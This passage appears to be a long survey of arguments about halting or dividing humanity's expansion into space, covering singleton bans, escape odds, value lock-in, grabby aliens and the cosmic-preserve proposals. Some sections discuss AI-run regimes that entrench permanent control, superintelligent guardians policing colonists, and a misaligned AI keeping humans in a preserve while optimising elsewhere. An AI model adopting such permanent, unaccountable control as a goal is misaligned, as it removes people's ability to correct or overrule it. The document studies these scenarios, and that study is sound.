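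He also considered a future in which 10 billion people on Earth live about as well as today, while 2 billion on Venus have breathing problems and half a million on Mars are sicker still. He thought this would be better than having no colonies according to most moral theories, as long as the settlers' lives were worth living. That is true on the total view, but it might be false on a critical-level view, and on person-affecting views there is no gain in creating the settlers.

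When pressed, Gottlieb said we should settle space, though he wasn't confident. His argument is consistent with waiting for better technology or more wisdom, unless the danger of extinction on Earth is especially high now.

### Leaving lifeless worlds alone

A different argument against expansion would apply even if every settler had a wonderful life. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston argued in 1986 that natural processes are valuable even where nothing lives, because they are the creative forces that produced everything in the universe, including life on Earth. Milligan defended a similar view of extraterrestrial environments in 2015. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, describe how such views could support preserving the whole cosmos, so that stars and planets would go on changing by themselves but no civilisation would radically alter them. Another argument for preservation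 is that people have no right to impose values from Earth on the rest of the universe.

If untouched nature is valuable enough, its value justifies a permanent halt, at least to any expansion that transforms the places it reaches. Waiting for settlers to become wiser or kinder would not answer this objection, because they would still transform the planets. Probes that only observed might be acceptable.

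Baum and Owe, who favour preserving Earth's surroundings and using the rest of the cosmos, were sceptical. They reasoned that since almost nobody thinks it would be good to turn Earth into a dead planet, it is clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. This is strong evidence that a living world is better than a lifeless one, but weaker evidence that we should turn a lifeless world into a living one. A defender of natural processes could object to both changes because both interrupt a planet's own history.

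Gottlieb doubted that a lifeless world could have a right to stay lifeless. He thought that building a giant roller coaster around Olympus Mons, a huge volcano on Mars, would be grotesque, but that people could settle Mars without doing anything like that. If they found microbes there, he would accept a delay so that scientists could study them, but not a permanent ban on settlement. These views support conditions on how people settle a planet.

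Someone who prefers Halt to Equal expansion in order to preserve untouched planets has to think that leaving a typical star's planets alone is worth more than a million excellent lives. The choice may be less stark if people can live as software, because on Bostrom's 2003 estimate the Sun alone could power all 10²⁸ lives in about 100,000 years, and every other star system could remain untouched. Someone who accepts the total view would still want to use the other stars.

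## Whether a singleton would stop expansion and could keep it stopped, 2021–2026

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argued that a strong world government may forbid people to settle other stars simply to protect what it has built at home. Rulers could therefore halt expansion even if they didn't care about preventing suffering or leaving planets untouched.

### Why rulers might forbid colonies

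Hanson expects a strong world government within a few centuries, because human organisations have long been growing in size and scope, and most people don't want governments to give up on a problem even after repeated failures, as with the war on drugs. He thinks a world government would probably limit economic competition, regulate fertility and try to stop people's values from drifting. It would have more to control once artificial life made up most of the population, because artificial life could evolve much faster than humans do.

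Independent colonies threaten all of this. A colony that sets its own rules can let its population explode, adopt strange values or outcompete industries at home, and its independence lowers the status of the people at the centre. Earth could try to govern the colonies, but a colony 25 light years away would wait 50 years for an answer to any question. Giving the colonists an equal say would slow government for everyone. And if one group escapes control and keeps spreading, it can undo every success elsewhere. Rulers who value their regulations may therefore ban settlement beyond some manageable distance.

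In a later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson described four possible endpoints for Earth's civilisation. Free expeditions might settle the galaxy, though their descendants could become powerful and strange enough to come back and fight for Earth. A catastrophe might be so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half a billion years that Earth can still support advanced life. Expeditions might leave under permanent constraints from Earth, which he thought "crazy hard" to arrange. Or a government might entrench itself and let nobody leave. He considered this last the biggest obstacle to reaching the stars, because once there was nothing left to invent, such a government would only have to keep control of Earth and wouldn't need to be flexible or innovative.

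Hanson's argument depends on colonies being ungovernable, which may not be true. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argued that machines with stable goals could settle distant galaxies and keep following the original plan without hearing from home. If two of their colonies met after millions of years, they could resolve differences by a procedure both had carried from the start. A government with such machines could also deal with runaway colonists by expanding first, since it is hard to found a rival civilisation in places the government already controls. Rulers who fear losing control therefore have reason to ban expansion if they can't build trustworthy machines, but to expand rapidly if they can.

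### What a singleton would have to want

Most goals give a singleton some reason to expand. A singleton that wants happy people, mathematical proofs or temples can make far more of them with billions of galaxies than with one star. Even a singleton that wants only to survive should eventually settle a few nearby star systems, because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues noted that if a group's values don't have diminishing returns to resources and don't discount the future, its main concern should be how the resources in space are used.

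Such a singleton would have to collect energy first, but it might then look idle for a very long time. Bostrom suggested that the best plan could be to save most of the energy until the universe is colder, when some computations become more efficient.

A singleton that chose to stay small would therefore need unusual goals. It might care only about Earth, want other planets left alone, or gain almost nothing it values from extra resources. It might also discount the future at, say, 1% a year, which would make distant galaxies practically worthless to it.

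Of these goals, only the wish to protect other planets gives a singleton a reason to stop anyone else. A singleton content with the solar system could let volunteers go, and a halt would then last only as long as nobody wanted to leave. One reader of Hanson's post thought that might be a long time, since people haven't even colonised the deep ocean as insurance against asteroids. But enthusiasts would have many chances to appear over a billion years, so a permanent halt probably requires a singleton that fears what settlers would become.

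The risk needed to deter a singleton from expanding depends on how much it could gain. If it can achieve 99.9% of what it wants at home, it should refuse to expand when doing so carries more than a 0.1% chance of losing everything. If it can achieve only half, it should accept any risk below 50%. Hanson's rulers are therefore most plausible if they already have nearly everything they want at home.

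### The chance that someone escapes

A ban has to work every year, but settlers need to get away only once. If the chance of an escape is *p* each year, and one year's result doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one escape in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ

| Yearly chance of an escape | Chance within a million years | Chance within a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 63% | Practically 100% |
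| One in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A halt meant to last a billion years would probably end early even if its chance of failing were only one in a billion each year. A reader of *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* pointed out that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, which the reader considered the country with the strictest limits on emigration.

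Leaving the solar system is much harder than crossing a border, but a very small craft might be enough. If Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram payload is feasible, accelerating it to a tenth of the speed of light would take about as much energy as a large power station produces in four hours, ignoring losses and the fuel needed to slow down. A singleton would then have to watch every installation of that size. It could still allow ordinary space travel, because slow craft that can't copy themselves pose little threat. Some escapes would also fail because the probe broke down or the singleton caught it.

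The formula assumes that the yearly risk never changes, but a regime can learn from its mistakes. If the risk started at one in 10,000 a year and halved every century, the chance of anyone ever escaping would be about 2%. So a ban could last indefinitely if its enforcement kept improving.

The opposite problem is that the regime may be wrong about the risk. Bostrom warned that when a calculation gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the calculation is flawed is often much larger. Suppose a singleton's engineers put the yearly chance of an escape at one in a trillion, but there is a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million. The chance of an escape within a billion years is then about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

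### Keeping the rule for millions of years

Past regimes have rarely kept their rules for long. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but the old religion returned after his death. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's argument that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Immortality alone would therefore do little to preserve a ban on expansion.

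An AI could do better because it needs no successor. It would have to keep learning about the world, though, and the main danger is that its values might change as it learned. To prevent this, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision. It could also ask many copies with different experiences and follow the majority. If these measures weren't enough, it could forbid the kinds of philosophy that might change the AI's mind, or stop technological progress altogether.

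Stopping progress would make a ban easier to keep, but it could leave people unable to escape the brightening Sun. If the regime forbade philosophy, it might also never discover that the ban was a mistake.

The regime would have to watch its people as well. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, using a separate AI to watch each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. But at the slowest historical rate that Finnveden and colleagues give, the price of computing falls sixfold every decade, so the bill would fall to about $3 trillion a year within 30 years. They also think much less surveillance might be enough if it focused on weapons of mass destruction, rival powers and unauthorised space travel.

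They were especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it was willing to stagnate. Barring alien interference, they thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they were less sure of this. These judgements are about what is possible if most of the world's powers agree to it, not how likely they are to agree.

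### How temporary power can become permanent

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes seven developments that could make today's choices last extremely long once AI can do everything humans can. He calls an effect path-dependent if it could easily have gone another way. The last column of the table applies each development to a ban on settlement.

| Development | Why power or values would last | What it would do to a ban |
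|---|---|---|
| Institutions run by AI | An AI enforces a constitution, and fresh copies check its decisions | The ban could be part of the constitution |
| Immortality | Rulers never have to hand over power | Those who made the ban could keep enforcing it |
| Designed beings | Each generation gets the values its makers choose | Nobody might want to leave |
| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs unshakeable | Supporters could never change their minds |
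| Extreme technological advancement | No new invention upsets the existing order | Nobody would invent a starship that is easier to hide |
| Global concentration of power | No outside rival forces a change | Would-be settlers would have no foreign ally |
| Strong defence | Nobody can conquer occupied territory | The regime would be safer, but so would any colony that got away |

A ban on expansion could be especially durable if a dictator's subjects were all designed to want to stay on Earth, because the dictator wouldn't need to spy on them. The halt would look voluntary, although somebody would have made the choice for them before they were born.

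MacAskill also argued that rulers don't need all this technology at the start. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each term is twice as long as the one before, 27 terms cover more than a billion years. But the regime has to survive every term, so even a small risk in each one matters. With a 90% chance of surviving each term, its chance of lasting a billion years is about 6%, and with a 99% chance it is 76%.

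*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, added that rulers could prevent disruption by banning technological development. It also pointed out that making the future more predictable doesn't necessarily make it better or worse. Immortal rulers, for instance, might entrench their mistakes or live long enough to learn from them.

Hanson was more sceptical, though he too worried about a permanent world government. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he doubted that one power could keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever. Even if one ruled Earth for a very long time, he expected it to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years.

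### Quiet and grabby civilisations

This prediction comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Loud civilisations expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control. Quiet ones lack at least one of these features, so a civilisation that never leaves home is quiet. The paper models loud civilisations as "grabby" ones, which prevent new civilisations like ours from arising in their territory and all expand at the same speed until they meet.

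The argument for grabby civilisations starts from how early humanity seems to have appeared. Advanced life may depend on several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all in time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. We might therefore expect most civilisations to arise far in the future, around small, long-lived stars.

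Grabby civilisations would explain why we are here so early in the universe's history. If they fill the universe early, a civilisation that sees none of them must have appeared before they arrived. Another explanation is that planets around small stars aren't habitable. Hanson and colleagues replied that this assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's. Life in ocean worlds, for example, might avoid many of the problems that planets around small stars have.

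They estimated the model's three quantities from what we can observe. Earth's history suggests the number of hard steps. The date humanity appeared suggests how often grabby civilisations arise, assuming this is a typical date for one to start. This works even if humans never become grabby, because the estimate depends on when they could. The empty sky suggests that grabby civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, since we would probably see some of their territory if they were slower.

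On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years. The estimate depends on a lot of theory and very little data. Finnveden and colleagues cited later modelling in which we would probably not see another civilisation for billions of years.

Hanson and colleagues calculate that, if grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, we should expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them become grabby. So either quiet civilisations are very rare, or almost all of them die out or stay quiet. If machines can expand as quietly as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts, some of the civilisations that appear to have halted may be spreading.

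### What a halt would leave to others

If humanity stops expanding, aliens may settle the places it could have settled, as Tomasik noted when he compared their settlement with ours. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they will eventually settle all of them, roughly MacAskill's estimate for our part of the universe if all life on Earth dies out. On the total view, this halves the expected loss from a halt if aliens would create as much value as our descendants, but doesn't reduce it at all if their civilisation would contain no conscious beings.

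Competition for space also reduces what humanity could gain. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each grabby civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable. If Equal expansion reached only 100,000 galaxies, it would contain about 5 × 10²² excellent lives instead of 10²⁸. That is still 50,000 times as many as Halt, so on the total view the case against halting still holds even if aliens take most of the universe.

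A halted civilisation could probably keep its solar system if defence were much easier than attack. Otherwise it would be the easy target that Ćirković described. Hanson thought rulers might ignore this danger because it is so distant, or tell themselves that nobody has proved aliens exist.

The possibility of aliens hardly matters if expansion stops for a few thousand or even a million years, and becomes a serious objection only if it stops for hundreds of millions.

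### Why free settlement could endanger everyone

Hanson's rulers fear for their own power, but colonies might also threaten everyone else. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argued that a single reckless group might be able to destroy a galactic civilisation through such means as self-copying machines, strange matter or vacuum decay. In vacuum decay, a disturbance would start a bubble of altered space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path.

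Such a disaster becomes more likely as the number of independent societies grows. If each of ten billion settled star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing one each year, the combined risk would be 1% a year, and civilisation would have a 63% chance of ending within a century. JordanStone therefore thought settlers would need an extremely widespread and effective system of government.

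One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that civilisations could defend themselves against some of these threats, such as self-copying machines, and that others depend on doubtful physics. This leaves vacuum decay as the most worrying case, because nobody could see it coming or stop it. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.

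Even if vacuum decay is possible, halting expansion offers only partial protection against it. A halt limits the number of human societies that could trigger vacuum decay, but not the number of alien ones, and someone in the solar system could still trigger it.

### A guardian on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, to enforce a short universal code. Colonists could govern themselves as they wished, but they couldn't seize other people's stars, create astronomical amounts of suffering or do anything that might destroy the universe.

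The guardian would have to travel with the colonists because punishment from a distance would come too late. If one galaxy conquered another, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they might then strengthen their own defences rather than start a war. The guardian would keep a decisive military advantage within its own star system, watch large industrial sites and inspect how people used their computers. It would let a new probe leave only if the probe carried another guardian and obeyed rules against wasteful racing.

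Guardians could also make agreements between distant societies possible. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to use some of their resources for the other's benefit. If one of them cheated, the other could take more than two million years to find out. Guardians at both ends could allow each to trust the other from the start.

The idea of guardians appears in a space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project. The code would be hard to write. According to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the supplement treats the definitions of torture and slavery as hard problems that a superintelligence might have to help solve. A code that was too broad could prevent moral progress forever, while clever colonists could get around one that was too narrow. Voters could change the code later, but as space expands, the most distant settlements will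 eventually stop receiving updates.

The guardians would also need to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and all time, to be well below one. With a guardian at each of 10²² stars, the chance that any particular guardian ever fails would have to be far below one in 10²². If all the guardians had the same design, one hidden flaw could affect every colony. Using different designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty.

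Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code. Hanson's view that permanent constraints on colonists would be "crazy hard" suggests that such a guarantee may never come. Republicans would also object to a guardian that people can't challenge or remove. Forethought partly answers this by proposing that guardians could switch themselves off once distant galaxies had lost contact with one another. On some cosmological theories, most lives would come after that point, but nothing would then prevent societies in those galaxies from causing terrible suffering.

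If the plan works, it removes much of the reason for a permanent ban. A singleton would need very reliable AI to keep everyone at home for a billion years, and with AI that reliable it could probably let people leave under supervision. The ban would still be easier to enforce than supervision, because it would have to cover only one star system.

### Temporary bans and open options

Forethought's plan might require a delay while people designed the guardians and debated the code. Forethought thinks the guardians must be ready before the first dangerous probe leaves, because a guardian that left later might never catch up. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Crawford suggested giving the United Nations more responsibility for space or creating a World Space Agency, either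 of which could administer a temporary ban.

A temporary ban on expansion is attractive because settlement can be as irreversible as a permanent halt. It can scatter people beyond control and permanently decide who owns the stars.

Bostrom wanted humanity to keep its options open and use the time to gain better judgement, better coordination and more powerful technology before choosing a future, without corrupting its values on the way. He argued that even if a reliable genie would grant any future and everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose one that looked wonderful but was badly flawed. A ban that stopped research or debate would defeat the purpose of keeping options open.

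Waiting is valuable only if people can still act on what they learn. Suppose expansion has an even chance of being very good or just as bad, and that further thought would eventually reveal which. Expanding now has an expected value of zero. Waiting for the answer is worth half as much as a good expansion, because people can expand if the answer is good and stay at home if it isn't. But if there is a 1% chance each century that the ban becomes permanent, a 1,000-year delay loses about 10% of that value, and a 10,000-year delay loses 63%.

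A ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. Finnveden and colleagues pointed out that a regime can increase its stability gradually, and that once it has built surveillance and central enforcement, extending them may take few additional resources. The officials who run the ban may also want to keep their power. An expiry date doesn't help much if the people who vote on renewal grew up with a strong aversion to leaving, or were designed to have one.

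Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what is likely to happen, not by what anyone is able to do. By their definition, a ban that parliament could repeal tomorrow is locked in if it is almost certain that no parliament ever will. To keep a ban temporary, people would need to preserve the technology for leaving, the freedom to argue for leaving, and a real chance of winning the vote. It would also help if the ban expired unless a large majority renewed it, because its supporters would then have to keep making their case.

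## Dividing the cosmos between preservation and use, 2022–2025

A ban on settlement leaves every distant star unused for the sake of the people at home. A singleton could instead keep human life within a border and use the rest of the accessible universe for something else. The civilisation humans started would then keep expanding after humans themselves had stopped. Writers worked out several such plans between 2022 and 2025, though the idea is older.

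### A preserve the size of the Milky Way

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered building an AI that would work out what is morally right and do it. He worried that the right act might always be the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so in that case the AI might turn everything within reach, including us, into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

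Bostrom preferred a compromise in which the AI leaves the Milky Way to humans and animals and converts all other galaxies. He thought someone could choose this and still give morality great weight, because the AI would achieve almost as much of the possible good as it would by converting the Milky Way too.

Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replied that the choice affects only the Milky Way, because the other galaxies become hedonium either way. He imagined that 10²⁴ beings might thrive there under Bostrom's plan, compared with 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if the AI converted it. He argued that choosing the smaller number would be far worse than any other immoral act in history. He compared dismissing the loss as a small fraction of the total with excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. He still shared Bostrom's preference for preserving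 the Milky Way, but didn't know what he would do if the choice were his.

A reader in *Superintelligence 24*, an online discussion of the book, thought it inhuman to deny people one galaxy after they had filled all the others with good. The reader also pointed out that they might still be uncertain about morality, which is the better reply. On the total view alone, Haggstrom is right, because a loss doesn't shrink when more is left over. Fractions matter to someone who is torn between moral theories or has to share power with people who hold different ones.

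### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Baum and Owe developed the idea in their 2022 preprint. According to his *Publications* page, Baum has since published a sole-authored paper with the same title in the April 2026 volume of the journal *Futures*.

The preprint begins with a thought experiment about a "cosmic genie" that will grant one wish. The genie can do anything that physics allows, anywhere within reach, but it can't do moral reasoning, so people have to tell it what to value and can't just ask it to do whatever is right. If they ask for as much welfare as possible, it may replace them with something better at producing or experiencing welfare.

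Baum and Owe found it difficult to say whether humanity should agree to die out if its replacement would be superior in every morally relevant way, because strong intuitions conflict. More value seems better than less, and belonging to the human species doesn't seem to matter in itself. But extinction seems a terrible loss, and it seems unfair to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love.

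Their answer is to preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and to "radically optimise" the rest of the accessible universe by rearranging it to produce as much value as possible. This leaves three things to decide:

- where to put the boundary
- what to optimise for outside it
- what to do inside it.

Unequal expansion and Crowded expansion both fit this description if the people of Halt stay at home, so agreeing to the plan doesn't settle whether the result would be wonderful or repugnant.

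Baum and Owe assume that life from Earth has no part in the optimisation, so human expansion would stop. They note that humanity has so far sent only five probes on their way out of the solar system, so people would be giving up something they have barely started. The plan is also a hedge against giving an AI the wrong goal. If someone told an AI to maximise happiness and it filled the galaxies with smiley faces, Earth would still have value, provided the AI respected the boundary.

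The most direct objection is that if optimisation is good, Earth should be optimised too. Someone who values rich ecosystems might prefer turning a desert into a forest to preserving the desert. Baum and Owe admitted that they couldn't definitively reject this argument. They were more doubtful about mixing the two kinds of life, with humans perhaps living as pets or historical specimens among superior beings. Those beings might get more enjoyment from an intact Earth, much as people do from a wildlife reserve. Baum and Owe also rejected the view that the whole cosmos should stay untouched, and left open how to compare plans that might produce infinite value.

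The question of replacement could come up again outside the boundary if the optimiser filled the nearest galaxies with minds and then discovered a better kind. It could leave the first minds alone and use the new design only further out, which would produce a series of rings around Earth. Baum and Owe also considered giving each moral view its own part of the cosmos and setting aside preserves around any inhabited planets.

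### What the boundary costs

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a 2020 paper by Shulman and Bostrom, considers giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. The digital minds in this case can turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can. On the total view, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90% as good as humans having everything. With 10²² accessible stars, the human share would be about 125 million stars for each of 8 billion people.

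For someone who maximises total wellbeing, the loss depends on the size of the preserve. The table compares it with the loss from delaying settlement, using Ord's estimate that one part in five billion of the reachable volume becomes unreachable each year. The last column uses Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ possible lives.

| Preserve | Share of resources | Delay that costs as much | Possible lives given up |
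|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 in 10²² | 16 microseconds | 10³⁶ |
| The Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | 3 months | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 0.01% of everything | 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 years | 10⁵⁴ |

The last column shows why Haggstrom's objection has force, since even one star could support an enormous number of lives. But the same arithmetic gives maximisers a reason to compromise, even by their own standards. If refusing to spare the Milky Way raised the chance of a civilisation-ending war by more than one in 20 billion, the expected loss would exceed the gain. Baum and Owe thought that disagreement over the cosmos could lead to such a war, perhaps while countries still had nuclear weapons.

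Access to the Sun could matter more than the size of the preserve. If the boundary kept anyone from using the Sun's energy to launch probes, and this delayed settlement by ten years, the loss would be 40 times that of giving up the whole Milky Way. But the launches Armstrong and Sandberg describe would need the Sun only briefly, so preservationists could let others use it while giving up little themselves.

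### Who loses

The loss is most obvious for people who want humans themselves to spread. Baum once made their case in the Nautilus article *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good*, arguing that colonising much of the universe would let humanity outlive its planet and accomplish far more. *Greening the Universe* (Owe, 2022) made an environmentalist case for expansion. A preserve limited to the solar system would leave humans without a home when the Sun dies, while one covering the Milky Way would give them at least 100 billion stars and far more time. The larger preserve would satisfy many supporters of human expansion, but not those who think humanity should always have another frontier.

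The compromise does much less for people who object to any use of the cosmos. A Milky Way preserve gives someone who values every untouched planet equally at most one part in 20 billion of what they want, and only if the humans inside leave its planets alone. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt, who wrote *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), opposes irreversible settlement until people have shown that robust safeguards against suffering exist. An opponent of this kind cares mainly about what happens outside the preserve. A reader in *Superintelligence 24* gave the example of a morality that values noble struggle and creates more suffering than happiness, which someone whose priority is preventing suffering would consider bad in any galaxy.

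So the compromise is cheap only when one side's concerns mostly end at the boundary.

Egalitarians may object to the gap in welfare and to the unequal standing of humans who depend on far more powerful neighbours. Shulman and Bostrom also saw a practical danger that fast-multiplying digital minds could vote to take away the human share and could strain public funds. If everyone received the same basic income, it might fall below what a human needs to survive.

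Shulman and Bostrom suggested creating a large majority of happy digital minds who wanted to keep the arrangement. They also proposed asking whether we would accept the same rules among humans. A limit on copying passes this test fairly easily, because we would probably limit reproduction if people could have a baby every few minutes. A permanent estate reserved for one group's descendants, regardless of what others need, is much harder to defend.

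### Ordinary values nearby, unusual ones far away

*Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, proposes many layers instead of two regions. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children or enjoying weekends with friends, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Most people have some of both. Mundane values mostly concern nearby places, the near future and human-scale amounts, while exotic values can also be satisfied in distant galaxies, in simulated worlds and after the last stars have burned out.

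The innermost layer would be much like today's world, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. People in the next layer would live for centuries, those further out would have mechanical bodies, and those beyond them would live in simulations. The outermost layers might contain nothing recognisably human, and perhaps nothing conscious.

The essay includes a simple bargaining model. Let *x* be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the share of distant resources. The two sides' scores are

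Mundane = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

Exotic = *x* + 100*y*

An equal split of everything between mundane and exotic values gives each a score of 50.5. If mundane values get everything nearby and exotic values get everything distant, each scores 100. Swapping the two regions would give each a score of 1.

The prediction that something like this will happen has four premises, each with a rough probability.

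| Premise | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the values that care most about them | 75% |
| Value composition | Both kinds of value have comparable influence | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | They still want different resources | 45% |
| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Persistence has the lowest probability because people's values may change, distant societies may break their promises, and attack may be easier than defence. A singleton that could guarantee persistence would raise the result to about 17%. But if it cared about only one kind of value, the second premise would fail and there would be no division.

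One commenter complained that the essay started from an attractive future and then looked for arguments that it would happen. The author accepted this and said the estimate could easily change. The commenter also said that some ideals can't coexist. One person may see wild nature as a place of terrible suffering, while another thinks that life managed entirely by AI would be torture. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care far more about the rest of the cosmos. The author had no good answer, though, for rival claims to the same place, such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem.

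The essay argues for dividing the cosmos by space rather than by time, because if ordinary life had all of it for a million years and exotic values then took over, someone would eventually have to tell people on Earth that their time was up.

It also proposes "firewalls" that keep people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones, so that ordinary life doesn't come to seem trivial. This is unfair to people who would be better off further out but don't know they could go. The essay's remedy is to move them outward when they die, if they would agree on reflection. This would give humans a way out that Baum and Owe's plan lacks, but only after a lifetime of not knowing about the outer layers, and someone else would have to judge what they would have wanted.

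### Trading galaxies, and how the trade can fail

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) treats the division as a trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have every other galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it wants, even if the minority started with little power. Forethought compares the minority to a collector who owns a small part of the world's wealth but can still buy most of the coins that show Julius Caesar, because their owners would rather have the money.

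This works when groups value different places or kinds of resource, or differ in their patience or attitude to risk. The groups must also trust one another, which superintelligent AI might make possible by enforcing contracts.

Two groups that both want as many distant galaxies as possible have much less to trade. Sharing many values may not help. If both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, they can't both use the same galaxy. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up only about one in 100 of the people who always want more resources. With equal bargaining power, altruists would get around 1% of the distant galaxies instead of nearly all of them.

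The date of the bargain therefore matters. People who still lack things at home might gladly trade distant galaxies for them, but once they are rich enough to have everything they want nearby, more galaxies may be the only thing left to ask for.

Threats could do more damage. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Bob must then either risk the animals' suffering or give up resources he could have spent on what he values. The people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so lose the most to those who do.

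Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. If the same resources can produce 100 times as much bad as good, using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel all the good from the other 99%. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. It isn't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that could prevent them.

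Trade also becomes less likely to produce a good future if only a few people have power, because the best moral views may have no one to represent them. This is a serious risk with a singleton. A ruler who wanted only a peaceful Earth would lose almost nothing by agreeing to divide the cosmos, but might have nobody to bargain with.

### Staying home without stopping everyone

A majority could also ban something that it cares little about but a minority values greatly, and a permanent ban on all settlement could easily be such a ban. If most people are content with the Milky Way, that is a good reason for them to stay there, but not a reason to stop others from using the remaining galaxies. To justify a universal halt, they would need an objection to what settlers would do there, such as the suffering settlers might cause or the danger they might bring back.

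On the total view, a local halt is acceptable only if something valuable happens elsewhere. If the optimiser fills the universe with smiley faces, the result is no better than Halt. On a simple person-affecting view, people alive today do as well in a secure preserve as in Halt, whatever happens outside the preserve.

To people living inside a preserve, a good division of the cosmos might look exactly like permanent disempowerment. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* counts it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI conserves humans as we conserve giant pandas and makes a nearly worthless future everywhere else. A future in which the preserve was fairly agreed and the rest of the universe was full of wonderful lives would be very different. But if the people inside lived behind a firewall, they could not check which future they were in.

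## Bounded value and futures that seem good enough, 2025–2026

In Halt, a hundred billion people at a time have excellent lives, and this continues for a billion years. It is hard to see this as a failure. If such a future is nearly as good as any other, a singleton that forbids expansion gives up very little, and nobody needs to bargain over distant galaxies.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill considered a common-sense utopia in which people choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. They concluded that the future can probably get much better than this, though someone who mainly wants people to live as they like may think it can't. According to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the gap between today's world and common-sense utopia might be very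 small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best futures within reach.

### Measuring a future by gambles

To judge whether one future is "nearly as good" as another, Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has value *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. They call any future above 0.5 "mostly great" and any above 0.9 a "eutopia".

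*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a truly best future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. It reports a strong intuition in favour of the guaranteed utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) describes a similar intuition that no future could be good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction.

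These intuitions don't show that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as any future. Refusing a gamble with a 10% chance of success implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1. To hold that view, someone would also have to refuse a gamble with an 80% or 90% chance of success, which is a much harder choice.

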